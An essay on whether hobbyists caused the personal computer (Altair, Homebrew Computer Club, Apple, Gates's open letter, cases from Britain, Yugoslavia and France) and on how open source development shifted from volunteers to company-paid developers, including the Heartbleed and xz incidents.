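Their problem was the lack of affordable chips. In 1971 John Blankenbaker, who had worked on computers since the 1950s, offered a small computer, the Kenbak-1, for $750 and sold forty-four. The same year, Intel released the 4004, the first *microprocessor*, which put a computer's whole processor on one chip. Intel followed it with the 8008 in 1972 and the much more capable 8080 in 1974.

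In March 1974 Nat Wadsworth, an electrical engineer in Connecticut, advertised a computer kit based on Intel's 8008 microprocessor, with prices starting at $440. In July *Radio-Electronics* published plans by Jonathan Titus, a graduate student, for a similar computer, the Mark-8. By the end of the year hundreds of people were building 8008 computers and trading advice through newsletters.

### The Altair

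The editors of a rival magazine, *Popular Electronics*, wanted a better computer than the Mark-8 for their own cover. Ed Roberts promised them one built on the 8080. His company, MITS, first sold light flashers for model rockets, then did well with calculator kits until larger firms undercut it. By 1974 it was $300,000 in debt. Roberts borrowed another $65,000 and persuaded Intel to sell him the 8080, whose list price was $360, for $75 each in bulk. Many histories, including *From ACS to Altair*, say the chips were discounted because of cosmetic damage. MITS and Intel denied this in writing in 1975, according to the encyclopaedia article *Altair 8800*.

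The Altair 8800 cost $397 as a kit and $498 assembled (Edwards, 2018, *The Altair 8800 Computer*). It came with 256 bytes of memory, enough for about three lines of text. Owners entered programs by flipping switches and read the results from a row of lights. They had to buy a terminal and more memory separately, and at first MITS was too far behind on orders to supply the parts for connecting them.

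Roberts needed to sell about 200 Altairs to break even. Forrest Mims, who had founded MITS with him, recalls in Make:'s *The Kit That Launched the Tech Revolution* that he predicted "a few hundred at most". MITS received 1,000 orders in February 1975. It had sold 2,500 machines by May and 5,000 by August, and customers waited months for delivery. A basic Altair could do almost nothing useful, so its buyers must have wanted a computer for its own sake. The historian Paul Ceruzzi, quoted in Poynter (2014), wrote that only at MITS had "the technical and social components of personal computing converged".

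Roberts had dreamed of building a computer since high school, but he designed the Altair to save his company, so he was not a tinkerer in Meyer's sense. Hobbyists contributed at this point by buying the Altair and then getting it to do something useful.

### The Homebrew Computer Club

On 5 March 1975, thirty-two people came to Gordon French's garage in Menlo Park, California, to see one of the first Altairs. Six had already built their own working computers, according to the first newsletter of the Homebrew Computer Club (1975). The group argued over how to write machine code and discussed what people would do with a computer at home. They suggested editing text, playing games, controlling the heating and sprinklers, and running "neighborhood memory networks". At the end, Marty Spergel, who sold electronic parts, held up an 8008 chip, asked who could use it, and gave it away.

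The Homebrew Computer Club ran on little money. According to its second newsletter, members had contributed $52.63 over three meetings. The club also printed what each member owned, needed and could offer. Most wanted to exchange programs and circuit diagrams or to buy parts together, and one complained about "many small business men trying to make a few dollars".

Those businessmen were there from the beginning. Lee Felsenstein, who chaired the meetings for years, writes in his memoir that his friend Bob Marsh saw the Altair on the magazine's cover in November 1974 and noticed that the box was almost empty. According to Felsenstein's *Homebrew Computer Club*, Marsh and two friends then formed Processor Technology to make the boards that would fill it, months before the club existed. In July 1975 the club's newsletter thanked a member for making photographic negatives of MITS's circuit boards,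 from which others could make copies, and advertised Marsh's 4-kilobyte memory board at $225. Elizabeth Petrick studied what members wrote between 1975 and 1977 for *Imagining the Personal Computer* (2017), and she also found that their belief in open information and access to computers left room for ambitions to sell.

Public money also helped, since the club met for years in an auditorium at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, a government-funded physics laboratory. Len Shustek, a graduate student who had been in the garage, writes for the Computer History Museum that the laboratory allowed no commercial business on site. Members therefore bought and sold in the car park of a nearby shopping centre. Inside the auditorium, builders set up their machines on card tables and usually shared the complete details.

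Homebrew is the best-documented club, but it was one of dozens. *The Hobby Computer Culture* (2025), from the same history as *From ACS to Altair*, argues that historians' attention to Homebrew has distorted the picture of hobby computing. A New Jersey club grew to 1,600 members, and one in southern California had about 8,000 before a failed bulk-buying scheme and lawsuits ended it. The first computer shop opened in Los Angeles in July 1975, and two years later there were five hundred. *BYTE*, the leading hobby magazine, had a circulation of 140,000 by 1978. Its advertisements let small manufacturers reach buyers, and the shops gave them larger and steadier orders than individual mail-order customers did.

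### The Apple I and Hewlett-Packard

After attending the first Homebrew meeting, Steve Wozniak began designing a computer to show the other members. In *Homebrew and How the Apple Came to Be* (1984), he explains that he chose the 6502 processor because it was the first he could buy over the counter for $20. The 8080 cost him $370, and distributors expected their customers to be companies. He handed out the circuit diagrams and went to people's houses to help them build their own.

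He also offered the design to Hewlett-Packard, where he worked. In a 1992 interview for the television series *The Machine That Changed The World*, he said that HP engineers came to his desk to admire it but could not think of a reason for the company to make it. In a later oral history, quoted in Slashdot's *Apple's Early Days*, he counted five refusals. His friend Steve Jobs offered it to Atari, the video game company where Jobs worked, and Atari also turned it down.

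Jobs and Wozniak founded Apple in April 1976, and HP gave Wozniak a legal release in May. Paul Terrell, who owned the Byte Shop computer stores and had met Jobs at the club, placed their first large order, for fifty assembled machines. Wozniak told the broadcaster WGBH that they built perhaps 150 Apple I computers. Felsenstein viewed the machine with "mild interest" and thought it had a poor future, since most members used a different family of processors. The members gave Wozniak advice and an audience, but they didn't foresee which of their machines would succeed.

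The Apple II, released in 1977, was closer to a finished consumer product. Wozniak had designed the arcade game *Breakout* with Jobs for Atari, and he added graphics commands, game paddles and a loudspeaker so that he could write a version in BASIC, a simple programming language, and demonstrate it at the club. Jobs wanted two expansion slots, but Wozniak insisted on eight. These were sockets for circuit boards that other people could design. Wozniak knew such slots from *minicomputers*, the smaller commercial machines of the period, such as Digital Equipment's PDP-8.

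By then Apple was no longer a hobby. Mike Markkula, who had retired early from the chip industry, invested $92,000, secured a $250,000 credit line and told Wozniak to leave Hewlett-Packard. Apple was one of many firms with roots in the club. Wozniak counted twenty-one in 1984, and the journalist John Markoff counted at least twenty-three in 2005. These counts don't show how many firms the same people would have founded without the club, and Processor Technology, for one, had already started.

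### Gates's letter

Hobbyists gave away circuit diagrams without much argument, because anyone who used one still had to buy the parts. A program on paper tape, however, cost almost nothing to copy. In 1975 Bill Gates, Paul Allen and Monte Davidoff wrote a version of BASIC for the Altair, and MITS sold it and paid them royalties. In Levy's account, somebody took a tape from a MITS demonstration in Palo Alto, and the Homebrew member Dan Sokol made copies. He gave them away at a meeting and asked people to bring back two for each one they took.

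Gates (1976) accused most hobbyists of theft in *An Open Letter to Hobbyists*, dated 3 February. Fewer than 10 per cent of Altair owners had bought BASIC, he wrote, although hundreds said they used it. The three programmers had spent most of a year on it and used more than $40,000 of computer time. Royalties from hobbyists came to less than $2 an hour. Three people working full-time for a year would work about 6,000 hours, so the royalties can't have been more than about $12,000. "Who can afford to do professional work for nothing?" he asked. The editor of the club's newsletter printed the letter and joked that it was the only MITS "software" they had ever reproduced.

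Gates had a reasonable argument that, although hobbyists would write programs for fun, few would spend a year documenting them and fixing errors without pay. Still, his own product depended on sharing. John Kemeny and Thomas Kurtz had developed BASIC at Dartmouth College with government grants and let others use it freely. Gates and Allen wrote their version on a Harvard computer that the Defense Department had paid for.

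Volunteers did produce a free alternative to Microsoft's BASIC. The magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* began as a way of publishing Tiny BASIC, a much smaller version of the language. Microsoft solved its copying problem by charging manufacturers instead of hobbyists, and by 1978 Commodore, Apple and Tandy had all licensed its BASIC. The copying probably did Microsoft less harm than Gates feared, and may have helped by making its version the one that programmers knew. But most of the important commercial software for the personal computer came from people who expected payment.

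### What companies and governments had already built

Hobbyists neither made microprocessors nor were their intended customers. Intel developed the 4004 for a Japanese calculator maker and the 8008 for a company that made computer terminals. MOS Technology, which sold the 6502 for $20 in 1975, intended it for cheap industrial controllers. The opposing argument is that once processors were this cheap, some company was bound to build a personal computer around one.

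Governments had paid for much of the earlier work on how people might use computers directly. In the 1960s the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, funded *time-sharing*, which lets many people at separate terminals use one computer at once. It also supported Douglas Engelbart's laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute. In San Francisco in December 1968, Engelbart publicly demonstrated a mouse, on-screen text editing and linked documents.

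Some of his colleagues later joined Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, whose staff built the Alto in 1973. The Alto was a computer for one person, with a mouse, a screen that could show a whole page and a connection to other Altos. Xerox made about 2,000 for its own offices, universities and government, but did not put the Alto on general sale.

Companies were also selling small computers. In April 1973 the French engineer François Gernelle and his colleagues delivered the Micral N, based on the 8008, to an agricultural research institute for about $2,000, a fifth of the price of a PDP-8. IBM released the 5100 in September 1975, with a screen, a keyboard and BASIC built in. It weighed about 50 pounds, and the cheapest version cost about $9,000.

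In 1977 two established companies entered the home computer market. Commodore, a calculator maker that had bought MOS Technology the year before, launched the PET. Tandy sold the TRS-80 through its Radio Shack stores for $600 including a screen, and did not need hobbyist clubs to explain it to customers. On this view, hobbyists filled the roughly two-year gap between the first cheap chip and the first mass-market product, and historians remember them because they wrote so much about themselves.

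### Comparing the two accounts

The two accounts lead us to expect different things, and the record can be checked against each.

| | If hobbyists were the cause | If chips, laboratories and large firms were the cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Home computers follow an active hobby | Home computers follow cheap chips, hobby or no hobby | Amateurs failed for years without microprocessors, but large firms that had them held back until 1977 |
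| Design | Machines that owners can alter and extend | Finished machines like the Alto or the IBM 5100 | Extendable machines modelled on commercial minicomputers |
| First buyers | Hobbyists | Offices, laboratories and schools | Hobbyists until 1977, then a wider public |
| Founders | Unpaid enthusiasts | People from the electronics industry | Mostly people who were both |

Gray's members tried for years to build their own computers and made little progress, while Roberts had a product within a year of the 8080's release. Hobbyists could not have built a personal computer much sooner. But cheap chips don't explain why the companies best placed to use them waited. In 1974 David Ahl, an employee of Digital Equipment, proposed a small version of the PDP-8 for homes and schools, and management rejected it. Hewlett-Packard and Atari turned down the Apple I two years later.

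Tandy needed the hobbyists more than the opposing account suggests. Don French, one of its buyers, had bought an Altair and argued for a Tandy computer. The company hired Steve Leininger to design it. He was a Homebrew member whom Tandy's managers had found working part-time in one of Terrell's shops. Even so, Tandy planned a first run of only 3,500, about one for each of its stores, which could use them for stock-keeping if nobody bought them. It sold more than 10,000 in about six weeks. Commodore is a better example of a company that would have gone ahead without hobbyists, since it owned a chip factory and employed Chuck Peddle, who had led the design of the 6502. But Peddle's earlier single-board computer had sold well to hobbyists, and in autumn 1976 Commodore had discussed buying Apple.

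**Design.** The Altair's magazine cover called it a "minicomputer kit", and many buyers had used minicomputers at work or university. The hobbyists kept the features they liked: expansion slots, published circuit details and a programming language that came with the machine. Other firms copied the Altair's connector, so a board made by one company worked in another's computer. Hardly anything from Engelbart's work or the Alto appears in these machines. Apple brought the mouse and windows to its own customers with the Lisa in 1983 and the Macintosh in 1984, after Jobs and his engineers visited Xerox. Research laboratories therefore influenced the design of late-1980s computers much more than that of the 1977 machines.

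The case that hobbyists caused the personal computer is strongest for its first buyers. Articles and letters in *BYTE* in 1976 were mostly about the machines, and the software they mentioned was usually games, especially *Star Trek*. The Micral used the same chip as the Mark-8, but its maker, R2E, sold it to organisations that needed a controller, and it did not lead to a home computer. Business buyers came in large numbers only after 1979, when Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston wrote VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers. They wrote it for the Apple II, and Dan Fylstra, the publisher who lent Bricklin one, had helped to start *BYTE*.

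### Founders and the garage

In the popular story, founders with no money or connections work in a garage and invent something that large companies had missed. Apple is the best-known example in computing. Audia and Rider (2005) tested this belief in *A Garage and an Idea*. They asked 204 business students what share of entrepreneurs start in a garage, basement, dormitory or kitchen, and the average guess was 48 per cent. They also interviewed people at 32 young American companies that had just received venture capital. Eight of these (25 per cent) had begun in such a place, and all eight had moved out once they found an office.

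Audia and Rider's more relevant finding is that 29 of the 32 companies were in a business related to the founders' earlier experience. An older study they cite found that 78 per cent of 46 founders of electronics and computer firms had worked in those industries before. Audia and Rider conclude that entrepreneurs are usually "organizational products" who gain their confidence, knowledge and contacts in someone else's company. The sample of 32 companies is small and includes only firms funded by investors, who may favour founders with a good employment record.

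They retell Apple's history in these terms. Jobs had a summer job at Hewlett-Packard as a boy and later worked at Atari. Atari's founder, Nolan Bushnell, introduced him to an investor, who referred him to Markkula. Markkula had worked at Fairchild Semiconductor and hired a former Fairchild colleague as Apple's first president. Wozniak tested Apple's BASIC on a computer at HP and did not resign from HP until the autumn of 1976.

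The hobby still mattered, even though the founders were not penniless amateurs. Hewlett-Packard did not want the Apple I, and thousands of engineers in the area had jobs and contacts like Wozniak's. The founders of personal computer companies had often spent their evenings with people who wanted such a machine, and Apple found both its critics and its first big customer at the club. The hobby gave engineers a reason to put the skills and income they got from the industry into a product that employers did not want.

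### Britain, Yugoslavia and France

Comparing other countries gives a rough check, since they could buy the same chips but had different companies and governments. But by 1976 enthusiasts everywhere had read about the Altair, so these countries are not independent cases.

British amateurs formed a computer club in 1973, two years before Homebrew. Chris Curry and Hermann Hauser founded Acorn in Cambridge in 1978, and recruited Sophie Wilson and Steve Furber through a student society whose members built their own computers. Acorn's first product was a kit. Its great success came after the BBC chose an Acorn design for a national computer literacy series in 1981 and the government helped schools to buy it. The BBC had expected to sell about 12,000, but Acorn eventually sold more than a million. Clive Sinclair instead sold his cheap ZX81 of 1981 by post, for £70 ready-made or £50 as a kit. So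 hobbyist groups supplied designers in Britain, as they did in California, but the BBC and Sinclair created most of the demand.

Yugoslavia had no company like Apple or Tandy, and its customs rules made it almost impossible to import a home computer legally. In 1983 Voja Antonić designed one, the Galaksija, that readers could build themselves. He avoided the need for an expensive video chip by having the processor generate the picture. A magazine published the plans, and about 8,000 readers wrote in to say they were building one. A Belgrade radio programme broadcast software as sound, which listeners recorded on cassettes and loaded into their machines. Hobbyists supplied a home computer that companies had not, but no lasting industry grew from it, and the builders still depended on foreign chips. Gerard Alberts and Ruth Oldenziel's collection *Hacking Europe* (2014) treats enthusiasts like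 these as people who adapted computers for their own purposes, rather than merely as late followers of California.

In France, Gernelle had a microprocessor computer on sale almost two years before the Altair, but no hobby market formed around it. In the early 1980s, most French households that used a computer service at home used the Minitel, a simple terminal that the state telephone company lent out for free and that depended entirely on computers elsewhere.

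The histories of the three countries suggest that homes could get computing without hobbyists, and that hobbyists alone were not enough to create an industry. Where hobbyists were active, people got machines they could program and alter.

### Who was left out

The people who wrote to the hobby magazines were not typical computer users. In a *BYTE* survey from late 1976, 99 per cent of respondents were men, 72 per cent had a degree, and the median income was $20,000, or about $123,000 in 2025 money. The known members of Gray's society were all men. In *Lee Felsenstein*, a Plutopia podcast interview, Felsenstein rejects the idea that hippies made the personal computer at Homebrew. He remembers a few hippies there, but more doctors and physicists.

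The hobby cost hundreds of dollars and assumed a knowledge of electronics, which inevitably limited who joined. Liza Loop, the first woman to join Homebrew, ran an educational computer centre in Cotati, north of San Francisco. She told members that she was "not primarily a computer person" and offered to help professionals communicate with children and beginners. Jerry Lawson, one of very few Black members, was an engineer at Fairchild who led the team behind its 1976 Channel F, the first game console with interchangeable cartridges. Neither is well known as a pioneer of home computing, although teaching beginners and selling software separately from the machine both became central to it.

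Nathan Ensmenger's *The Computer Boys Take Over* (2010) examines the earlier history of the companies where many hobbyists learned their skills. Women had done much of the early programming, but in the 1950s and 1960s employers began to choose programmers by aptitude tests and personality profiles, which favoured men who liked puzzles and had little interest in people. The hobby's membership partly reflected whom the industry had been hiring.

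*The Hobby Computer Culture* traces the story, told by the magazines and repeated by journalists in the 1980s, that hobbyists seized the computer from a "priesthood" of corporate operators. That story leaves out time-sharing, through which thousands of people had already learned to enjoy using a computer directly. Joy Lisi Rankin's *A People's History of Computing in the United States* (2018) describes students and teachers in New England, Minnesota and Illinois who wrote programs, played games and exchanged messages on shared machines in the 1960s and 1970s. They shared as freely as the Homebrew members, but they used computers that schools, universities and governments paid for.

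Laine Nooney makes a related criticism in work on Roberta Williams, who designed the adventure game *Mystery House* at her kitchen table in 1980 and founded a software company with her husband. Nooney argues that adding Williams to the list of pioneers is not enough if historians still define a pioneer as someone who builds hardware in a garage. Nooney's *The Apple II Age* (2023) focuses instead on software and on the publishers and ordinary buyers who had to work out what a home computer was for.

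These omissions affect our understanding of what caused the personal computer as well as who deserves credit for it. If many Altair buyers already loved computers because of time-sharing, public spending on education and research created some of the demand that appears spontaneous in the hobbyists' account.

### Whether, when and what kind

Personal computers would almost certainly have come without the hobbyists. Processors were getting cheaper for reasons unrelated to the hobby, and Commodore, at least, had the chips, the engineers and experience of selling to the public. Shustek, who attended Homebrew from its first meeting, thinks the revolution "would have happened anyway", but that the open sharing of information at the club made it happen sooner.

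Any estimate of how much sooner the personal computer arrived because of hobbyists is a guess. Tandy's first computer came thirty-one months after the Altair appeared on a magazine cover, and it relied on an Altair owner and a Homebrew member. Without them, Tandy might have waited another year or two, or until another company had shown that the computers would sell. A delay of a decade seems unlikely, because makers of calculators and video games were already putting microprocessors into products for the home.

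The hobbyists probably had more influence on the kind of computer people got. Home computing could have taken other forms. In April 1975 John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, used the Homebrew newsletter to propose a club whose members would rent time on a shared computer from terminals at home, for an estimated $75 a month. Game consoles, another possibility, ran only the programs their makers allowed. Both would have brought computing into homes, but users could not have opened the machine and added to it.

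The people who bought the Altair and the Apple II wanted to do that, and the companies that sold to them had to allow it. In 1981 IBM, which had no history of selling to hobbyists, released a personal computer with five expansion slots and Microsoft's BASIC, and published the circuit diagrams.

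## How open software moved from volunteers to paid staff

The July 2026 letter credits open source software to pioneers of the 1980s. Programmers had already been sharing source code, the text of a program as its author writes it, for decades, and most of them did so at work. Volunteers became important in the 1980s and 1990s, after companies had started to withhold their source code. By 2008 employers were paying for most of the work on Linux.

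### Shared code before anyone campaigned for it

The laboratories and companies that bought early computers usually wrote their own programs or changed the ones that came with the machine. According to *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history* (Kelkar, 2026), manufacturers often supplied the source code, partly because a program for one computer rarely ran on another. In 1955 users of the IBM 704, the model that MIT's students could not touch, founded a group called SHARE to exchange programs. Many founding members were aerospace companies around Los Angeles. They competed, but they shared programs because each would otherwise have had to write the same basic routines.

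Manufacturers could afford this because customers were paying for the hardware. *Two Bits*, an anthropologist's history of free software (Kelty, 2008), puts the turning point in 1968, when IBM faced an antitrust suit and decided to sell software separately. A year earlier, Informatics had priced a business program, Mark IV, at $30,000, and its president recalled that potential buyers were "astounded".

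AT&T held a monopoly on the American telephone system, and its agreement with the government prevented it from selling software, as Cook (2010) explains. For a while, it therefore licensed Unix to universities for a nominal fee. The Catholic University of Nijmegen got its licence in December 1974, which cost $150 with no royalty, according to Bell Labs' *Old licenses and prices*. John Lions, a lecturer at the University of New South Wales, paid the same that month, according to *On the Early History and Impact of Unix*. The tape normally included the source code. Universities could change the program as they liked but could show it only to their own staff and students.

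Bell Labs offered no support, so users fixed bugs in Unix themselves and sent their fixes to Ken Thompson, who put about fifty of them on a tape. The company's lawyers kept delaying its release, perhaps because outsiders had written many of the fixes and it was unclear who owned them. Then somebody claimed to have found a copy on Mountain Avenue, the street where Bell Labs stood, and the tape spread. The lawyers telephoned the licensees and demanded, with threats, that they destroy it.

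Lions printed the whole source code with a line-by-line commentary for his students. AT&T allowed only licence holders to have the book, so students elsewhere passed round photocopies of photocopies. Kelty calls Unix "the most widely and deeply understood trade secret in computing history".

AT&T tightened its terms once it saw Unix as a product. From about 1979 its licence forbade universities to teach from the source code, and its break-up in the early 1980s left it free to sell software. Osterloh and Rota (2005) write in *Open Source Software Development* that the 1983 commercial version came without source code and cost $50,000 a licence. Universities still paid only $400 that year, and $800 for the next release, but AT&T wanted another $16,000 from any university that used Unix for its own administration.

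### Stallman's licence

Siegel (2026), who co-founded the investment firm Two Sigma, had the office next to Richard Stallman's at MIT in the 1980s. He remembers years of argument over Stallman's view that everyone should be free to use, learn from and improve source code. Stallman left his MIT job in early 1984 so that the university could not claim ownership of GNU. He still needed an income, so he sold tapes of his text editor, GNU Emacs, for $150 each. The Free Software Foundation, which he started in 1985, paid other programmers to write parts of GNU.

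An earlier quarrel over Emacs had convinced him that goodwill was not enough. James Gosling, a graduate student, had written a version for Unix and let people copy it, then sold it to a company. Stallman had used some of Gosling's code in his own version and had to replace it. His answer was the GNU General Public License (GPL) of 1989, which relies on ordinary copyright:

1. Copyright law forbids anyone to copy, change or distribute a program without the author's permission.
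2. The author gives everyone that permission, for any purpose, including sale.
3. In return, anyone who distributes the program or a changed version must also provide the source code, and must give the recipients the same permission.
4. Anyone who breaks this condition loses the permission, and any further copying infringes the author's copyright.

Stallman called the arrangement *copyleft*. A company that adds a feature to a copyleft program can use the new version in its own offices without telling anyone. If it sells the new version, its customers are entitled to the source code, and any of them may publish it. Other open source licences, known as *permissive*, have no such condition, so a company can sell a closed version of a program it got for free.

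Copyleft has a gap. If a company runs a modified program on its own servers and lets customers use it over the internet, the GPL does not require it to publish anything, because it never distributes a copy. Few companies worked this way in 1989, but many do now.

### Linux and Apache

By 1991 GNU had a compiler and many other tools but no working kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware. Andrew Tanenbaum, a professor in Amsterdam, had written a small Unix-like system called Minix after AT&T banned teaching from its Unix code. Minix's discussion group grew to about 40,000 people, but Tanenbaum turned down most suggested improvements because he wanted students to be able to read the whole system. Linus Torvalds used Minix and wanted more from it. He announced his own kernel as "just a hobby, won't be big and professional like gnu", took contributions from strangers,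 and adopted the GPL in 1992.

Torvalds was a tinkerer in Meyer's sense, but a free Unix would probably have arrived without him. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had been improving Unix since the 1970s, later with Defense Department money, and had replaced most of AT&T's code. Versions for personal computers appeared in 1992. An AT&T subsidiary then sued, and the case lasted until 1994 and put many users off. Torvalds said in a 1993 interview that if the Berkeley system had been available for his computer when he began, Linux would probably never have happened.

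Apache, which delivers web pages to browsers, was built by people in the course of their jobs. Rob McCool, a student, had written the original server at a publicly funded supercomputing centre in Illinois. When he left in mid-1994, eight webmasters who ran his program on their own sites pooled their corrections and released them together. Version 1.0 followed on 1 December 1995, and by 2001 Apache ran on about 60 per cent of websites, according to von Hippel's *Innovation by User Communities* in MIT Sloan Management Review. The webmasters had reason to share their corrections because none of them sold server software.

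Amateurs therefore supplied one important piece of open software, perhaps the best known, while universities and employers supplied much of the rest.

### Who writes the code

Karim Lakhani and Robert Wolf surveyed open source developers for *Why Hackers Do What They Do* (2005). In 2001 and 2002 they wrote to people working on active projects at SourceForge, then the main website for hosting such software. About a third replied, 684 developers from 287 projects. When asked for their main reasons, 45 per cent chose intellectual stimulation, 41 per cent wanted to improve their skills, and 59 per cent needed the program for work or for themselves. In an earlier report on this survey, which Osterloh and Rota cite, more than 70 per cent said they lost track of time while programming.

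Only 13 per cent of the developers surveyed were paid directly for the project, but 55 per cent had written code for it during working hours. Most of them had a supervisor who knew, though 17 per cent of the whole sample had done it without their supervisor's knowledge. Lakhani and Wolf counted about 40 per cent as paid contributors, who spent roughly 50 per cent more hours a week on open source than the volunteers did. Keen developers were probably more likely to answer, so the survey may exaggerate how much people enjoyed the work. Still, dividing developers into amateurs and professionals would have missed many people whose employers were paying for their work without having decided to.

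The Linux kernel has much better records, because every change carries its author's name. Companies were already funding most of the developers' work in the roughly three years up to 2008, according to a report covered in Linux Pro Magazine's *Linux Foundation Survey Confirms Professionalism of Linux Kernel*. Corbet, Kroah-Hartman and McPherson (2012), in *Linux Kernel Development*, counted over 1,000 developers from nearly 200 companies in each release. Unpaid developers' share of the changes fell from 14.6 per cent in the 2012 report to 7.7 per cent in the 2016 report, according to ADTmag's *Linux at 25* (2016).

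More recent counts come from LWN, a news site for Linux developers. Its editor, Jonathan Corbet, attributes 3.9 per cent of the changes in Linux 6.19, released in February, to people with no employer behind them (*Development statistics for 6.19*, 2026). He could not identify the employer, if any, behind another 9.8 per cent. LWN labels the first group "None", meaning people known to work in their own time, and the second "Unknown", meaning people about whom the editors have no information (*2.6.39 development statistics*, 2011). The table compares these figures with LWN's counts for three other releases, including Linux 6.9 and Linux 7.0 (LWN, 2026).

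| Linux release | Known to be unpaid | Employer unknown | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 (May 2024) | 6.8% | 7.4% | 14.2% |
| 6.15 (May 2025) | 6.4% | 8.9% | 15.3% |
| 6.19 (February 2026) | 3.9% | 9.8% | 13.7% |
| 7.0 (April 2026) | 4.2% | 11.7% | 15.9% |

Part of the recent fall in volunteers shown in the first column may only mean that LWN knows less about who the contributors are, since the last column has hardly moved. Even if every unknown contributor were a volunteer, paid developers would still make about five changes in six.

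Volunteers have lost more ground among the maintainers, the people who decide which changes go in. A maintainer who accepts somebody else's change adds a sign-off to it. By LWN's count, maintainers without an employer gave 7.1 per cent of these sign-offs in one release from the late 2000s, and they gave 1.6 per cent in Linux 6.19. LWN also calculated that one change in eight in Linux 6.15, released in 2025, passed through a maintainer at Meta.

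Intel made the most changes to Linux 6.19, 11.1 per cent, and Google made the second most among known employers. Chip companies contribute so much because a chip sells better if Linux runs well on it. The Cleveland ironmasters who owned ore mines shared their furnace designs for a similar reason. The companies pay their own developers, and very little of the money goes through a common fund. The Linux Foundation, the industry body that hosts the project, had revenue of about $311 million in 2025 and allocated $8.4 million to the kernel, according to Linuxiac's *The Linux Foundation Spent $8.4 Million on the Linux Kernel Project*.

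Newcomers still arrive in large numbers, but most leave soon. Corbet followed 5,424 people who first contributed between 2019 and mid-2022. He found that 36 per cent contributed to one release and never returned, and just under 20 per cent contributed to any release in 2025. A release usually has about 300 first-time contributors. Linux 7.3, released in October 2026, had 807, along with a record 18,765 changes, according to *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

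### What a few developers are worth

In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated what it would cost to hire programmers to rewrite the open source packages in companies' products and on websites. They used inventories of those packages and calculated the cost of each from its number of lines of code. Writing every package once would cost $4.15 billion. If open source did not exist and each company had to write its own version of every package it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion, about 2,100 times as much.

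The larger figure, which open source advocates often quote, is what companies save by not duplicating work. Few would spend that money, because many would buy a commercial product or manage without. The figure is better evidence of how often companies reuse open software than of what they would pay for it.

Hoffmann and colleagues also found that 5 per cent of the developers created 96 per cent of the $8.8 trillion. Their method favours anyone who wrote a small component that thousands of companies use, so the other 95 per cent may have written good programs for small audiences. Still, the figures are a reason to be careful about attributing open source's value to its large number of contributors. Letting many people contribute does matter, because nobody knows in advance who the 5 per cent will be.

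### Do many readers find the bugs?

The programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known argument for open source in his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997). He compared two ways of building software. In the "cathedral", a small group works in private between releases, as he thought the developers of GNU Emacs did. In the "bazaar", developers release unfinished versions often and accept corrections from anyone, as Torvalds did with Linux. Raymond tried the bazaar method on his own mail program and was pleased with the result. He summed up its advantage as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". His longer version of the claim requires many testers as well as many developers, since one person may notice a fault and another may understand it.

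If each reader independently has a 1 per cent chance of spotting a particular bug, the chance that at least one of *n* readers finds it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 63 per cent for a hundred readers and about 2 per cent for two. The chance of finding a bug therefore depends on how many people actually read the code, which we cannot infer from a licence that lets everybody read it.

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, the open source software that encrypted a large part of the web's traffic. To check that a connection still worked, one computer could send another a short message, state its length, and ask for it back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever came next in the other computer's memory, including passwords. The faulty code had one author and one reviewer. It was in public releases for two years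 before researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently in 2014. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Raymond replied that nobody had been looking. That defends his claim but makes it much less useful to a company choosing software, which can seldom tell who has looked at the code.

Lasse Collin maintained xz, a compression tool used in most Linux systems, as an unpaid hobby. In 2022 several accounts complained that he was too slow and pressed him to share control, and he mentioned his poor mental health in reply. A contributor called Jia Tan, who had been sending useful changes since 2021, became a maintainer. In early 2024 Jia Tan released two versions with a deliberate backdoor, hidden code that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on other people's machines. Jia Tan disguised most of the code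 as test data and put the script that activated it in the release packages but not in the public repository, where people would normally look.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the first bad release and before the main versions of Linux had adopted it. He could read the code and work out what it did because the project was open, but that openness had also let the attacker join by doing work that an exhausted volunteer needed done.

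AI tools have recently begun reviewing the code too. In August 2026 Torvalds said that an unusually large test release contained many fixes from AI code review, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026). Two cycles later, development opened with 19,671 changes, a record that Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) also attributes to AI. Raymond was right that more reading finds more bugs, but thousands of paid developers had missed many that AI tools have now found in the world's most closely watched open source project.

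### Why the sharing did not stop

The Bessemer steel mills and the Wright brothers eventually stopped sharing. The Zurich economists Osterloh and Rota ask why open source programmers did not. In their account, rivals share while nobody knows which design will become dominant, because they have much to learn and little to lose. Once one design is dominant, firms compete on small improvements and keep them private. Unix followed this path until about 1983. Linux then copied an established design, so by that account it should have been a bad candidate for sharing.

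Their explanation begins with the fact that sending in a correction takes a programmer almost no time or money. Copying is free, and Unix-like systems consist of separate modules, so someone can repair one without understanding the others. If everyone in a project of 100 people has to coordinate with everyone else, there are 4,950 pairs. If they split into ten modules of ten people, and only the ten module leaders talk across modules, there are 45 pairs within each module and 45 among the leaders, or 495 in all.

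Even when contributing takes little effort, people who do it willingly tend to stop if others exploit them, as a company would by taking their work and making it proprietary. Copyleft licences forbid this, but somebody has to enforce them, and whoever does so does the work while everyone benefits. Osterloh and Rota argue that open source had enough people who cared about the rules for their own sake. Their example is KDE, a Linux desktop that relied on a component whose owner, Trolltech, did not offer it on open source terms. Many developers thought KDE was excellent but still refused to support it. They started a rival, GNOME, and Trolltech eventually changed its licence.

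Copyleft cannot be the whole explanation, because Apache lasted without it. Anyone could sell a closed version of Apache, and some companies did. But the owner of a private version has to refit every private change each time the public version is updated. Linux 6.19 brought in 14,344 changes in seventy days. A company with a private driver would have to check it against all the relevant changes, then do the same again ten weeks later. Contributing the driver passes much of that work to the maintainers. For a fast-moving project, this is probably a stronger reason to share than the licence, and it applies even to companies that don't care about hacker values.

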